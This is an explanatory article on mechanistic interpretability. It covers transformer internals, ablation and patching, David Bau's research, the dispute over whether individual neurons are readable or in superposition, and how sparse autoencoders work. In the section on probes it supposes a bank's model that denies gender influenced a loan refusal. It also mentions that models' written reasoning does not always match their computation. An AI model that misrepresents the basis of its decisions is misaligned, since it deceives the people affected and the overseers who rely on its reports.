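# How Fully Can Large Neural Networks Be Explained? Open Problems in Interpretability

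## What would a complete explanation of a neural network be?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by examining its internal parts and how they interact. A neural network is a program that performs a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose its layout and the data it learns from, and an automatic training procedure then adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. Nobody decides what any one of those numbers is for. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks, and the companies that build these networks do not fully understand how they work.

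Researchers can explain some of what neural networks do. For example, they have traced how a language model recalls that Miles Davis played the trumpet and how it repeats a phrase from earlier in a text. A complete explanation would cover all of a model's behaviour rather than a single task or answer. Whether anyone can produce one for a large model is an open question, and part of the difficulty is deciding what would count as complete.

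### Inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of network that predicts text. Given a passage, a transformer outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, described this to the podcast host Yascha Mounk as a multiple-choice question with about 50,000 options (*David Bau on How Artificial Intelligence Works*).

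The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions. If xₜ is the vector for token number t as it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

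yₜ = xₜ + Σₕ Aₕ(x₁, …, xₜ)

zₜ = yₜ + M(yₜ)

and zₜ goes on to the next layer.

In the upper equation, each Aₕ is an attention head, and Σₕ adds up the outputs of all the layer's heads. A head compares token t with the tokens up to that point, gives each a share of its attention, and adds information from them in those proportions. Information passes from one token to another only through heads, so a model needs them to use a name from three pages back.

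M, in the lower equation, is the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time. Its hidden units are the neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the vector by its own weights and adds up the results. Its output is roughly this total if the total is positive, and zero if it is negative. Each neuron's output scales its own fixed vector, and M(yₜ) is the sum of these scaled vectors. After the last layer, a decoder turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

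A transformer contains two kinds of numbers. Weights, also known as parameters, stay the same once training ends. Activations are the values that the model's components take, and they change with every prompt. Researchers who have the model on their own machines can read every weight and activation. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this access to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, yet even this much data does not let anyone predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

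Researchers can also change the numbers inside a network, and most of their evidence comes from doing this. Ablation means removing a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average, to see what changes. For example, researchers might switch off one neuron in a network that adds digits and check whether it still answers 7 to 3 + 4. Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of the network into another to test what it causes. Researchers might record an activation while the network computes 3 + 4, then insert it while the network computes 5 + 4. If the network answers 7 instead of 9, that suggests the activation carries the first digit.

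Both operations can mislead. Quanta Magazine reports that models often contain several independent groups of components that do exactly the same thing, and that when researchers deactivate one part, others sometimes take over its function. An ablation with no visible effect is therefore weak evidence that the component was idle.

### Decomposition, description, validation

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse-engineering of a neural network into three steps. Researchers first split the network into components (decomposition), then propose what each component does and how the components interact (description), and finally test whether the proposal is right (validation).

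For a network that adds digits, a researcher might take neurons as the components, propose that one group of them detects when the sum reaches ten, and then ablate that group. If the proposal is right, the network should get sums of ten or more wrong and still get smaller sums right. If something else happens, the description may be wrong, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong components. A neuron that helps with two unrelated jobs, for example, has no short and accurate description. Sharkey and colleagues argue that an architecture's ready-made parts (neurons, attention heads and layers) are often poor choices for this reason. A common explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, though Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the evidence for it.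 Many researchers have looked for better parts with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active features.

The paper also defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour successfully or to reach other practical goals. An advantage of this definition is that people can test it. A researcher who feels enlightened but predicts nothing new has not understood the network, nor has someone who predicts its outputs only by training a second opaque network to imitate it. But understanding in this sense comes in degrees. An engineer who finds and removes the cause of one bad behaviour has understood something while knowing nothing about the rest of the model, so the definition requires much less than a complete explanation would.

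Bau is one of the paper's 29 authors, who come from universities, non-profit groups and companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper combines their perspectives and does not necessarily reflect each author's view, so its claims are not evidence of what Bau thinks.

### Four demands on an explanation

Besides completeness, people want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it matches the computation the model performs and not only its outputs. They also want it to be short enough for a person to follow and valid on inputs that its author did not use to build or check it. An explanation can meet some of these demands and fail others.

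Imagine a small network that takes two digits and outputs their sum. There are 100 possible pairs of digits. Suppose that one group of neurons finds the last digit of the sum as if on a dial numbered 0 to 9, starting at the first digit and moving on by the second, so that 7 + 5 lands on 2. Another group decides whether to put a 1 in front. The training data happened to lack the pair 9 + 9, and on that pair the group that supplies the 1 fails, so that the network answers 8. (Arithmetic on a dial is known as modular addition, and Sharkey and colleagues use it as an example too.)

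Someone who has seen only the outputs might say that the network adds the two digits. This explanation is as short as one can be, and it gives the network's answer for 99 pairs out of 100. But it is not faithful, because it does not describe how the network computes the answer. It would fit a network that had memorised a table of answers equally well. The difference between the two networks would matter to anyone who wanted to change the network. Ablation could probably tell them apart, since removing a neuron from the memorising network should cause errors on only a few pairs, while damaging the dial should cause errors on many.

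At the other extreme, one could print every weight together with the instructions for using them. Because this printout is the network itself, it is faithful, complete and correct for every input, including 9 + 9, but it is useless to a reader. Even for this network, it might run to thousands of numbers. The parameters of Llama 3 405B, a language model whose weights Meta released in 2024, take up 1.6 terabytes.

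An account of the dial alone is short and faithful to the part it describes, but it leaves out the leading 1. It correctly predicts the network's answer for the 55 pairs whose sum is below ten and, by luck, for 9 + 9, but not for the other 44. An account that also includes the neurons that supply the 1 is correct for every pair in the training data, but it predicts 18 for 9 + 9, where the network answers 8. A researcher who drew all the test cases from the training data would miss this error and might well call the account complete.

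Adding "except for 9 + 9" corrects the account in a few words. An account of a large model may need far more exceptions, and each one makes it more complete but harder to follow. The number of exceptions is an empirical question, and nobody has counted them for large models.

Explanations of real models can also be faithful but incomplete. In *Knowing What Neural Networks Know*, Bau describes his group's study of how language models handle requests such as "find the fruit in this list". When the question comes after the list, certain attention heads, which the group named filter heads, encode what to look for and pick out the matching item. When the question comes before the list, the model can instead check each item as it reads it and store a mark on it. A researcher who tested only one order could describe one mechanism faithfully without knowing that the other existed.

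### David Bau's research

Bau came to these questions through image recognition. In 2017, while a doctoral student at MIT, he and his colleagues published *Network Dissection*, a method for measuring how closely individual units in a vision network match human concepts. As Bau describes it, they assembled 1,197 human-labelled visual concepts and scored every unit by how well its activity marked the parts of an image that showed each concept. Individual units matched the concepts much better than random mixtures of the same units. If the network had spread its concepts evenly over all directions, the mixtures should have done as well. In *Network Dissection*, Bau (2017) called the result "a hint that networks may be decomposing problems along human-understandable lines".

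A match of this kind is a correlation, and a unit that activates for trees may have no influence on what the network does with trees. In 2019 Bau and colleagues tested for such influence in a network that generates pictures of scenes, where they found units specific to trees, doors and windows. By forcing these units on or off, they could make the network draw the objects or leave them out. In 2020 they ablated (removed) sets of units from an image classifier. The network's accuracy on any one class of picture depended on a small set of units, and the units that mattered for more classes were easier for people to interpret.

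Bau then turned to language models. In 2022 he, Kevin Meng and two colleagues investigated where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They used causal tracing, which corrupts a network's hidden states and then restores them one place at a time, to find which restorations bring back the right answer. The traces pointed to MLP layers. The team then changed a small set of weights in GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model applied the false fact in sentences very different from the one used to make the edit.

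A successful edit is much better evidence than a correlation, but it does not prove that a fact is stored in one place. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers can sometimes change a model's knowledge of a concept by altering one part of the model, even when there is strong evidence that the concept is stored in another. A successful edit shows that changing one location is enough to change the answer, but it does not show what the other locations contribute.

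In 2024 Bau's group reported a similar finding for tasks. If a prompt contains a few examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, a language model will continue the pattern. The group found a small number of attention heads that carry a vector representing the task. When they inserted this "function vector" into the model as it processed unrelated text, the model performed the task there.

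Experiments of this sort need access to a model's activations, which the companies that sell the most capable models do not usually give. Publishing the weights helps only researchers who can run the model. Bau (2024), in *Resilience and Interpretability*, estimated that running Llama 3 405B takes about $2 million of hardware, even for a few small experiments, and concluded that open models are "effectively closed" too. His answer is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service with $9 million of funding from the US National Science Foundation that lets scientists inspect or alter any step of a large model's computation remotely.

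### The difficulties that Bau names

In the same 2024 talk, Bau listed three big problems for interpretability. The first is to find out what information a vector encodes. The second is to explain how a network's weights hold knowledge, which in his view consists largely of mappings from one vector to another, such as one from the name "Miles Davis" to a vector that represents the musician and his trumpet. The third is to explain reasoning, in which vectors travel along complicated pathways through the network that together make up an algorithm. He added that the field would probably find better abstractions than these.

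The logit lens decodes vectors partway through a model by applying the decoder from the model's end to the residual stream. In a second interview with Mounk, Bau gave the example of a model translating the Spanish word *gato* (cat) into Portuguese. Although the Portuguese word is also *gato*, the vectors about halfway through the layers decode to English words like "cat" and "feline", and sometimes to the Chinese word for cat. Bau takes this as a sign that the model passes through a representation of the concept that belongs to no particular language.

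In that interview he also gave his shortest statement of the general problem: "what does it know, and what does it use?" Neuroscientists may need five years to study a handful of neurons, while computer scientists can record billions of signals in minutes, so the hard part is sifting them. To answer the first question, researchers train a probe, a much simpler network that predicts some property from the model's activations. Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard used this method to show that a chatbot's activations contain fairly accurate guesses about the user's age, gender and education. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one might work out the user's gender by itself from clues in the text, and its success would then be little evidence of what the model knows.

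Even a good probe doesn't show whether a model uses the information it finds, which may be, as Bau put it, "just hanging around". His example is a bank's model that turns down a woman's loan and denies that her gender played any part. Models have been trained not to admit to such things, so the denial doesn't show whether gender affected the decision. A patching experiment would help. Researchers would change the model's representation of the applicant from female to male, keep every other detail of the file the same, and see whether the decision changes. Minneker (2026), in the university lecture *Interpretability*, likewise separates the representational evidence that probes give from the causal evidence that patching gives. The experiment depends, however, on how well researchers know the way the model represents gender. If they have found only part of the representation, the model may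 still use the rest.

Models have so far had limited success at explaining themselves. Many now write out their reasoning before they answer, and Bau considers this text worth reading but "not the full story", since studies have found that it does not always match what the network computes. Several laboratories have also tried to train models to report on their own neurons, but he says these attempts have largely failed. Results have been somewhat better at a higher level of description. His student David Atkinson trained models on about a hundred choices made by a fictional customer in an ice cream shop, then asked them to rate on a numerical scale how much the customer cared about chocolate or the size of the cone. Large models could do this, although their training included only choices and no ratings. In early results, they succeeded when training had stored the information in the earlier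 layers and failed when it was too close to the output.

In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) argues for pursuing old questions, such as what thinking, belief and meaning are, even where there is no practical reason to. He also wants to answer questions closer to the field's daily work. He told Mounk that some kinds of network are very good at keeping concepts apart, so that a single neuron or direction carries one concept, "for reasons we don't fully understand". Without knowing those reasons, a researcher who finds one concept neatly separated cannot tell whether to expect the same of the next.

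Bau also asks, "What is the right level of abstraction to use when understanding a huge network?" With Evan Hernandez and others, he tested one possible answer on more than 40 relations, such as the one between a person and the instrument they play. A transformer's layers are highly non-linear, and a description of every neuron involved would be very long. Yet for many of the relations, a run of layers behaved almost like a single linear operation that turns the vector for the person into the vector for the instrument. This description is shorter but leaves out detail about the individual layers, and it does not work for every relation. Bau returned to the question with Aaron Mueller and other colleagues in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026. A mediator is a component through which an input affects the output, and the candidates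 range from single neurons to entire layers.

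## Can a network be understood neuron by neuron?

Neurons are the smallest of these candidates, and researchers tried them early. As Feucht and Bau explain in *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), a neuron's output feeds into later layers, so single neurons seemed likely to represent variables that are meaningful in those layers' computations.

Another reason to start with neurons is that the non-linear step in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately. For example, two neurons with totals of 3 and −1 output roughly 3 and 0. If we described the same step along axes turned by 45 degrees, each output would depend on both inputs, and the description would be longer. The residual stream has no such natural axes, because the layers only add vectors to it.

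By 2023 much of the field had nevertheless given up on explaining networks neuron by neuron, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who studied the network with Chris Olah, recalls that almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in language models seemed no easier. In 2023 a team at Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated project at OpenAI in the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure.

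### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition became the leading explanation. A small example shows how it works, with three features and only two dimensions.

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the strengths of the features, each of them zero or positive. Give each feature a direction of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network stores the sum h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃, which is just two numbers. To read feature 1 back, it takes the dot product of h and w₁, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The dot product of any two different directions here is cos 120° = −0.5, so

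w₁ · h = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

and the other two readings follow the same pattern. The terms with −0.5 are interference from the other features. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative reading with zero.

| Strengths (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
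| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active alone, the ReLU removes all the interference and the network recovers the feature perfectly. When two equally strong features are active, the network recovers each at half strength. If one of the two is less than half as strong as the other, it disappears from the output. Three equally strong features cancel out.

The arrangement is therefore useful when features are rarely active together. If each of the three features is active on 1 input in 100, independently of the others, two or more will be active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000. A network that gave the first two features a dimension each and dropped the third would fail on the 100 inputs in 10,000 where the third is active.

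Interference is also much weaker in larger spaces. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, or 0.016, compared with 0.5 in the example. A large network could therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, although the interference adds up. With 100 other features active at full strength, the typical interference with a reading would be about 0.16.

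The example also shows how superposition could produce polysemantic neurons. The first number in h is x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃, so it changes with all three features, even if they are unrelated. Many other arrangements would have worked about as well. If neurons behave like this, researchers learn almost nothing from knowing which features share a neuron, and they have to separate the features before studying them. Sparse autoencoders were the main attempt to do so.

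But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Features can be perpendicular to one another and still not line up with the neurons. Suppose that one neuron outputs 0.7a + 0.7b and another outputs 0.7a − 0.7b, where a and b are unrelated features. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are as many neurons as features, and the features don't interfere with each other. A researcher can separate them by choosing new axes, without a dictionary that has more entries than there are neurons.

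In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Bau and colleagues treat the choice of unit as a research question in itself. Neurons are plainly part of the model, and researchers do not have to train a second network to find them. Other directions in activation space may match human concepts better, but researchers have to search for them, and what they find can depend on the method.

### The return to neurons

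Sparse autoencoders are appealing partly because only a few of their features are active at a time, which keeps explanations short. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are just as sparse. They also built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. It uses gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an activation changed slightly, so researchers do not have to ablate every neuron in turn. This makes neurons a practical unit for circuits, but a small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody can describe.

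In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the start-up Goodfire, made the bolder claim that people can describe most neurons. He helped find the original evidence for superposition but now thinks he misread it. He says the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. If he is right, the neuron should also respond to V shapes that aren't part of a cat or car, and it should ignore cats and cars that show no V.

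Some of the early evidence came from a circuit in InceptionV1 that appeared to spread a car feature over a set of unrelated dog neurons. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah thought the feature was being stored there and that later neurons would recover it from the combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He also never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

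Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition were at work, one would expect the smaller networks to combine more unrelated things in each neuron instead.

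This is good evidence that an image classifier can have readable neurons, and that a shortage of space does not necessarily make them unreadable. It is weaker evidence about language models. InceptionV1 sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, while a language model has to store a vast number of facts and may need to compress them much more.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to detect things closely related to what it already detects during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, the last layers were messy again, but the least readable neurons he could find had expanded in this way to reasonably related features.

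For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in this kind of model computes two totals from the residual stream, passes one (the gate) through a smoothed ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. The product can be positive or negative, and the neuron may do different things in each case, so he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand about 2–4%.

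According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems any easier. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis. But in November, he and his colleagues at Goodfire published measurements that other people can check.

Those measurements come from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most neurons in such a model belong to groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts. To test how many of these neurons matter at any moment, the team first set the weakest 92.2% of each token's activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%.

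They then looked at what neurons do when strongly active. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a mode for tornadoes, but it is rare. They concede, however, that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic".

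Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also helped the team write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with descriptions that merely sound plausible.

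In another test, the team ablated a neuron and replaced its activations with ones simulated from its description. In the range where the neuron is highly active, this undid 73% of the damage that the team considered restorable. The share of all the damage could be lower, since that figure excludes damage the team considered unrestorable. The team also replaced only one neuron at a time, and errors might build up if thousands were replaced together.

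### What neurons add to the output

Most descriptions of neurons concern the inputs that make them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what neurons output. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, and the context determines only the amount and the sign, so *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) describes the neuron as a "context-gated steering vector."

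One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would find hacking and the Bible and would probably call the neuron polysemantic, even though it has the same effect on the output in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

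Shone and Dunlap use this approach to address three old objections to explaining networks neuron by neuron. One is that neurons mix unrelated concepts. They report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Another is that representations change from one layer to the next. They tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and report that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

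They only partly rebut the last objection, that facts are spread over many neurons. They agree that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still work out how the model recalls it, though the explanation will be longer than "this neuron stores the fact".

The 1% figure supports a narrower claim than Cammarata's. A neuron could fire on dozens of unrelated kinds of text and still pass this test, as long as its contribution made sense each time. The figure also depends on the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read the outputs. The lens reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers, using averages over many positions in text of how small changes at one layer affect later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits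 Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average, and they built a version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Repeating the 1% test with this version would show how much the noise matters.

### Who decides what counts as one job?

Cammarata acknowledges that his 90% figure depends on several choices. Counting weaker activations adds related things to what a neuron responds to. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A neuron can also look more mixed than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have some unrelated functions until someone noticed that it often activated when the word "boat" was about to appear. The tool didn't reveal this because it only showed the preceding text. In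 smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations.

He doesn't think much depends on the exact number, and cares more about why things share a neuron. But the counting rule matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether neurons are good units. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

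Recursive generalization makes this problem harder. Someone who saw only the neuron's responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic, but someone who had watched it develop would not. This is a good reason to study neurons during training, but people are also very good at finding links after the fact. Cat faces and car fronts, for example, both have a V shape and a pair of round, shiny spots. If any chain of associations counts as one job, very few neurons will count as polysemantic.

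One possible control is to mix the top passages of two randomly chosen neurons and ask the same judge how many jobs the mixture has. If the judge often answered "one", the 90% figure would mean little. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) has announced a labelling study to test the figure.

Tigges and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by grouping a neuron's activations primarily by their causes and effects, and secondarily by the similarity of the texts. This criterion is better because researchers can test it by experiment, but someone must still decide how similar two small circuits must be to count as the same mode.

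A second kind of control compares neurons with other directions in the same space. If random mixtures of neurons also had one main mode each, that property would not be a reason to prefer neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of modes, but the 95% and 73% figures do not compare neurons with other directions. In image networks, individual units passed such a test in Bau's *Network Dissection*.

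Random directions are a fairly weak baseline, however. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a network's activations vary most. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, explanations based on principal components were both more complete and easier to interpret than those based on neurons. This is compatible with the earlier result, because neurons can be better than random directions and still worse than well-chosen ones. If Cammarata is right that architecture determines how readable neurons are, a modern network might give a different result.

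The 95% accuracy for descriptions has a similar weakness, because random text is easy to tell apart from the passages that activate a neuron. The description "Colorado" will separate passages about Denver from passages about cookery, even if the neuron responds to all the western states. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. A judge with 95% accuracy can also raise many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 passage out of 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

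### How many neurons does a model need?

The team removed all the weak activations together, 92.2% of the total, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Because that rise includes any combined effect of the weak activations, it is stronger evidence that the model can do without them than thousands of separate ablations would be. It does not show that 92.2% of the neurons are useless, since a neuron that is weak on one token may be strong on the next.

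A 2.9% rise in average loss could come from slightly worse predictions on all tokens. If all tokens started with the same loss, it could also come from a loss almost four times as high on one token in a hundred, with no change on the others. If those few tokens were the key steps in a chain of reasoning, the weak activations would matter very much.

Tigges and colleagues tested only one model, and they left its "shared expert", a group of neurons that is active for every token, untouched. Counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons they kept from about 8% to about 18%. inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together in the model Tigges and colleagues used, including those in the shared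 expert, the model needed 12% of them.

The comparison between sizes matters more for explaining large models. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), bigger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families, by a factor of 1.4 in Granite, 2.3 in OLMo and 6.1 in Qwen3.

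So larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but they are still harder to read in full. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need 33 days without a break to read the descriptions of all the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token. A researcher can shorten the list by asking about one behaviour, as Arora and colleagues do with their circuits, but then the explanation covers only that behaviour.

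Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are. Their strongest activations fall on unusually few distinct tokens, but inneratom-ai found that this holds only for the tokens that the router sends to each expert. In two models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. The effect may not carry over to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. inneratom-ai has not yet tested that model.

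### What readable neurons leave unexplained

According to Newsroom America, Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center put the share of the best models' internal computation that anyone understands at below 0.01%, and wrote that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because Cammarata estimates how many neurons have a simple description, while Hilton means how much of the model's computation anyone can explain.

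A neuron's label can be correct and reveal very little about the computation. In the digit-adding network from the previous section, a researcher might find that one neuron is active when the first digit is 7 and another when the second digit is 5. The researcher could label every neuron this way without noticing that together they work like a dial. Explaining the network also requires describing how the neurons interact, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of neurons. Goodfire's work on modes is a start, since it records what drives each neuron and what uses its output.

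It is also unclear which kinds of text the descriptions hold for. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous testingthewaters asks what texts Goodfire drew its conclusions from and suggests harder ones, including patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, random nonsense, system prompts, and "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The writer also proposes that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than we could learn by reading the prompt, so a "Colorado" label on a passage about Colorado would not be enough.

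Even perfect labels for neurons would leave the residual stream unexplained. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the "John" neuron, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Each neuron adds a vector to a residual stream that has only 4,096 numbers per token. A 4,096-dimensional space can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so the neurons' vectors have to overlap, even if every neuron has one clear function.

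Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained transformer near its full capacity, but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference noise, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. She also cites VPD, a method that splits a model's parameters into subcomponents. It found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons, but if the neurons were in superposition, it should have found more.

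On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and the superposition hypothesis could also be right about the vectors that pass between them. A researcher could then describe the neurons that write to and read from the residual stream, but would still need a way to separate the features mixed together in it. Attention heads, which have no neurons to label, also read from this mixture.

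## What do learned features miss?

Most researchers who want to separate the features mixed together in the residual stream use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For MLP layers, they often use transcoders, which are second networks that imitate the layer's output. Both produce a dictionary of learned features that people or other models can label. But a good label doesn't help much if the model doesn't compute with that feature.

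### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

Let h be a vector of activations, such as one token's residual stream. An SAE turns h into a list of feature strengths, z, and then turns the list back into a copy of the vector, ĥ:

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The upper equation is the encoder. For each learned feature, it takes the dot product of h with one row of the matrix E and adds a bias (a fixed number) from b. The function σ then sets many of the results to zero. In the simplest SAEs, σ is a ReLU, which sets only the negative ones to zero. The lower equation is the decoder. Each column of D is the direction of one learned feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's strength in z, sums the results, and adds another bias.

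A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually learns many more features than there are numbers in the vector it reconstructs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined an SAE with 24,576 features for GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 numbers per token. On average, about 74 of the features were active at once.

To train an SAE, researchers minimise a loss with two terms:

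L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the vector and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is α times the sum of the feature strengths. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction in D at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

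Many newer SAEs control sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest strengths for each token and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to zero.

A transcoder uses the same two steps as an SAE, but it takes the vector y that enters an MLP layer and learns to produce the layer's output, M(y), so its error term is ‖M(y) − (Dz + c)‖². Because it links features of the input to changes in the output, it describes a computation rather than the contents of a vector, as an SAE does.

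The example of three features in two dimensions from the previous section shows what the SAE loss rewards. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, h is w₁ + w₂, which has length 1. An SAE that uses the three original directions and the simple readings from that example assigns features 1 and 2 a strength of 0.5 each, so its copy is half of h. The squared error is 0.25, and the penalty is α(0.5 + 0.5) = α.

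Now suppose the SAE has a fourth learned feature, d₄ = w₁ + w₂, and each feature's reading is 2(d · h) − 1, where d is its direction. After the ReLU, only the fourth feature is active on this input, at strength 1, so the error falls to zero while the penalty stays at α. The SAE also rebuilds each original feature perfectly when that feature appears alone. Training therefore favours a dictionary with four entries, although the network has only three features.

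### How much of the model survives?

Researchers can test an SAE by putting ĥ in place of h inside the model and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. They often report the result as "loss recovered", which compares the damage with that of removing the layer altogether. Suppose that the model normally has a loss of 3.0, that the loss is 3.2 with the SAE inserted, and that it is 10.0 when researchers set the layer's activations to zero. The score is then

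(10.0 − 3.2) / (10.0 − 3.0) = 6.8 / 7.0 ≈ 97%

The score is high mainly because removing the layer raises the loss so much. If removing it had raised the loss only to 4.0, the same SAE would have scored 80%.

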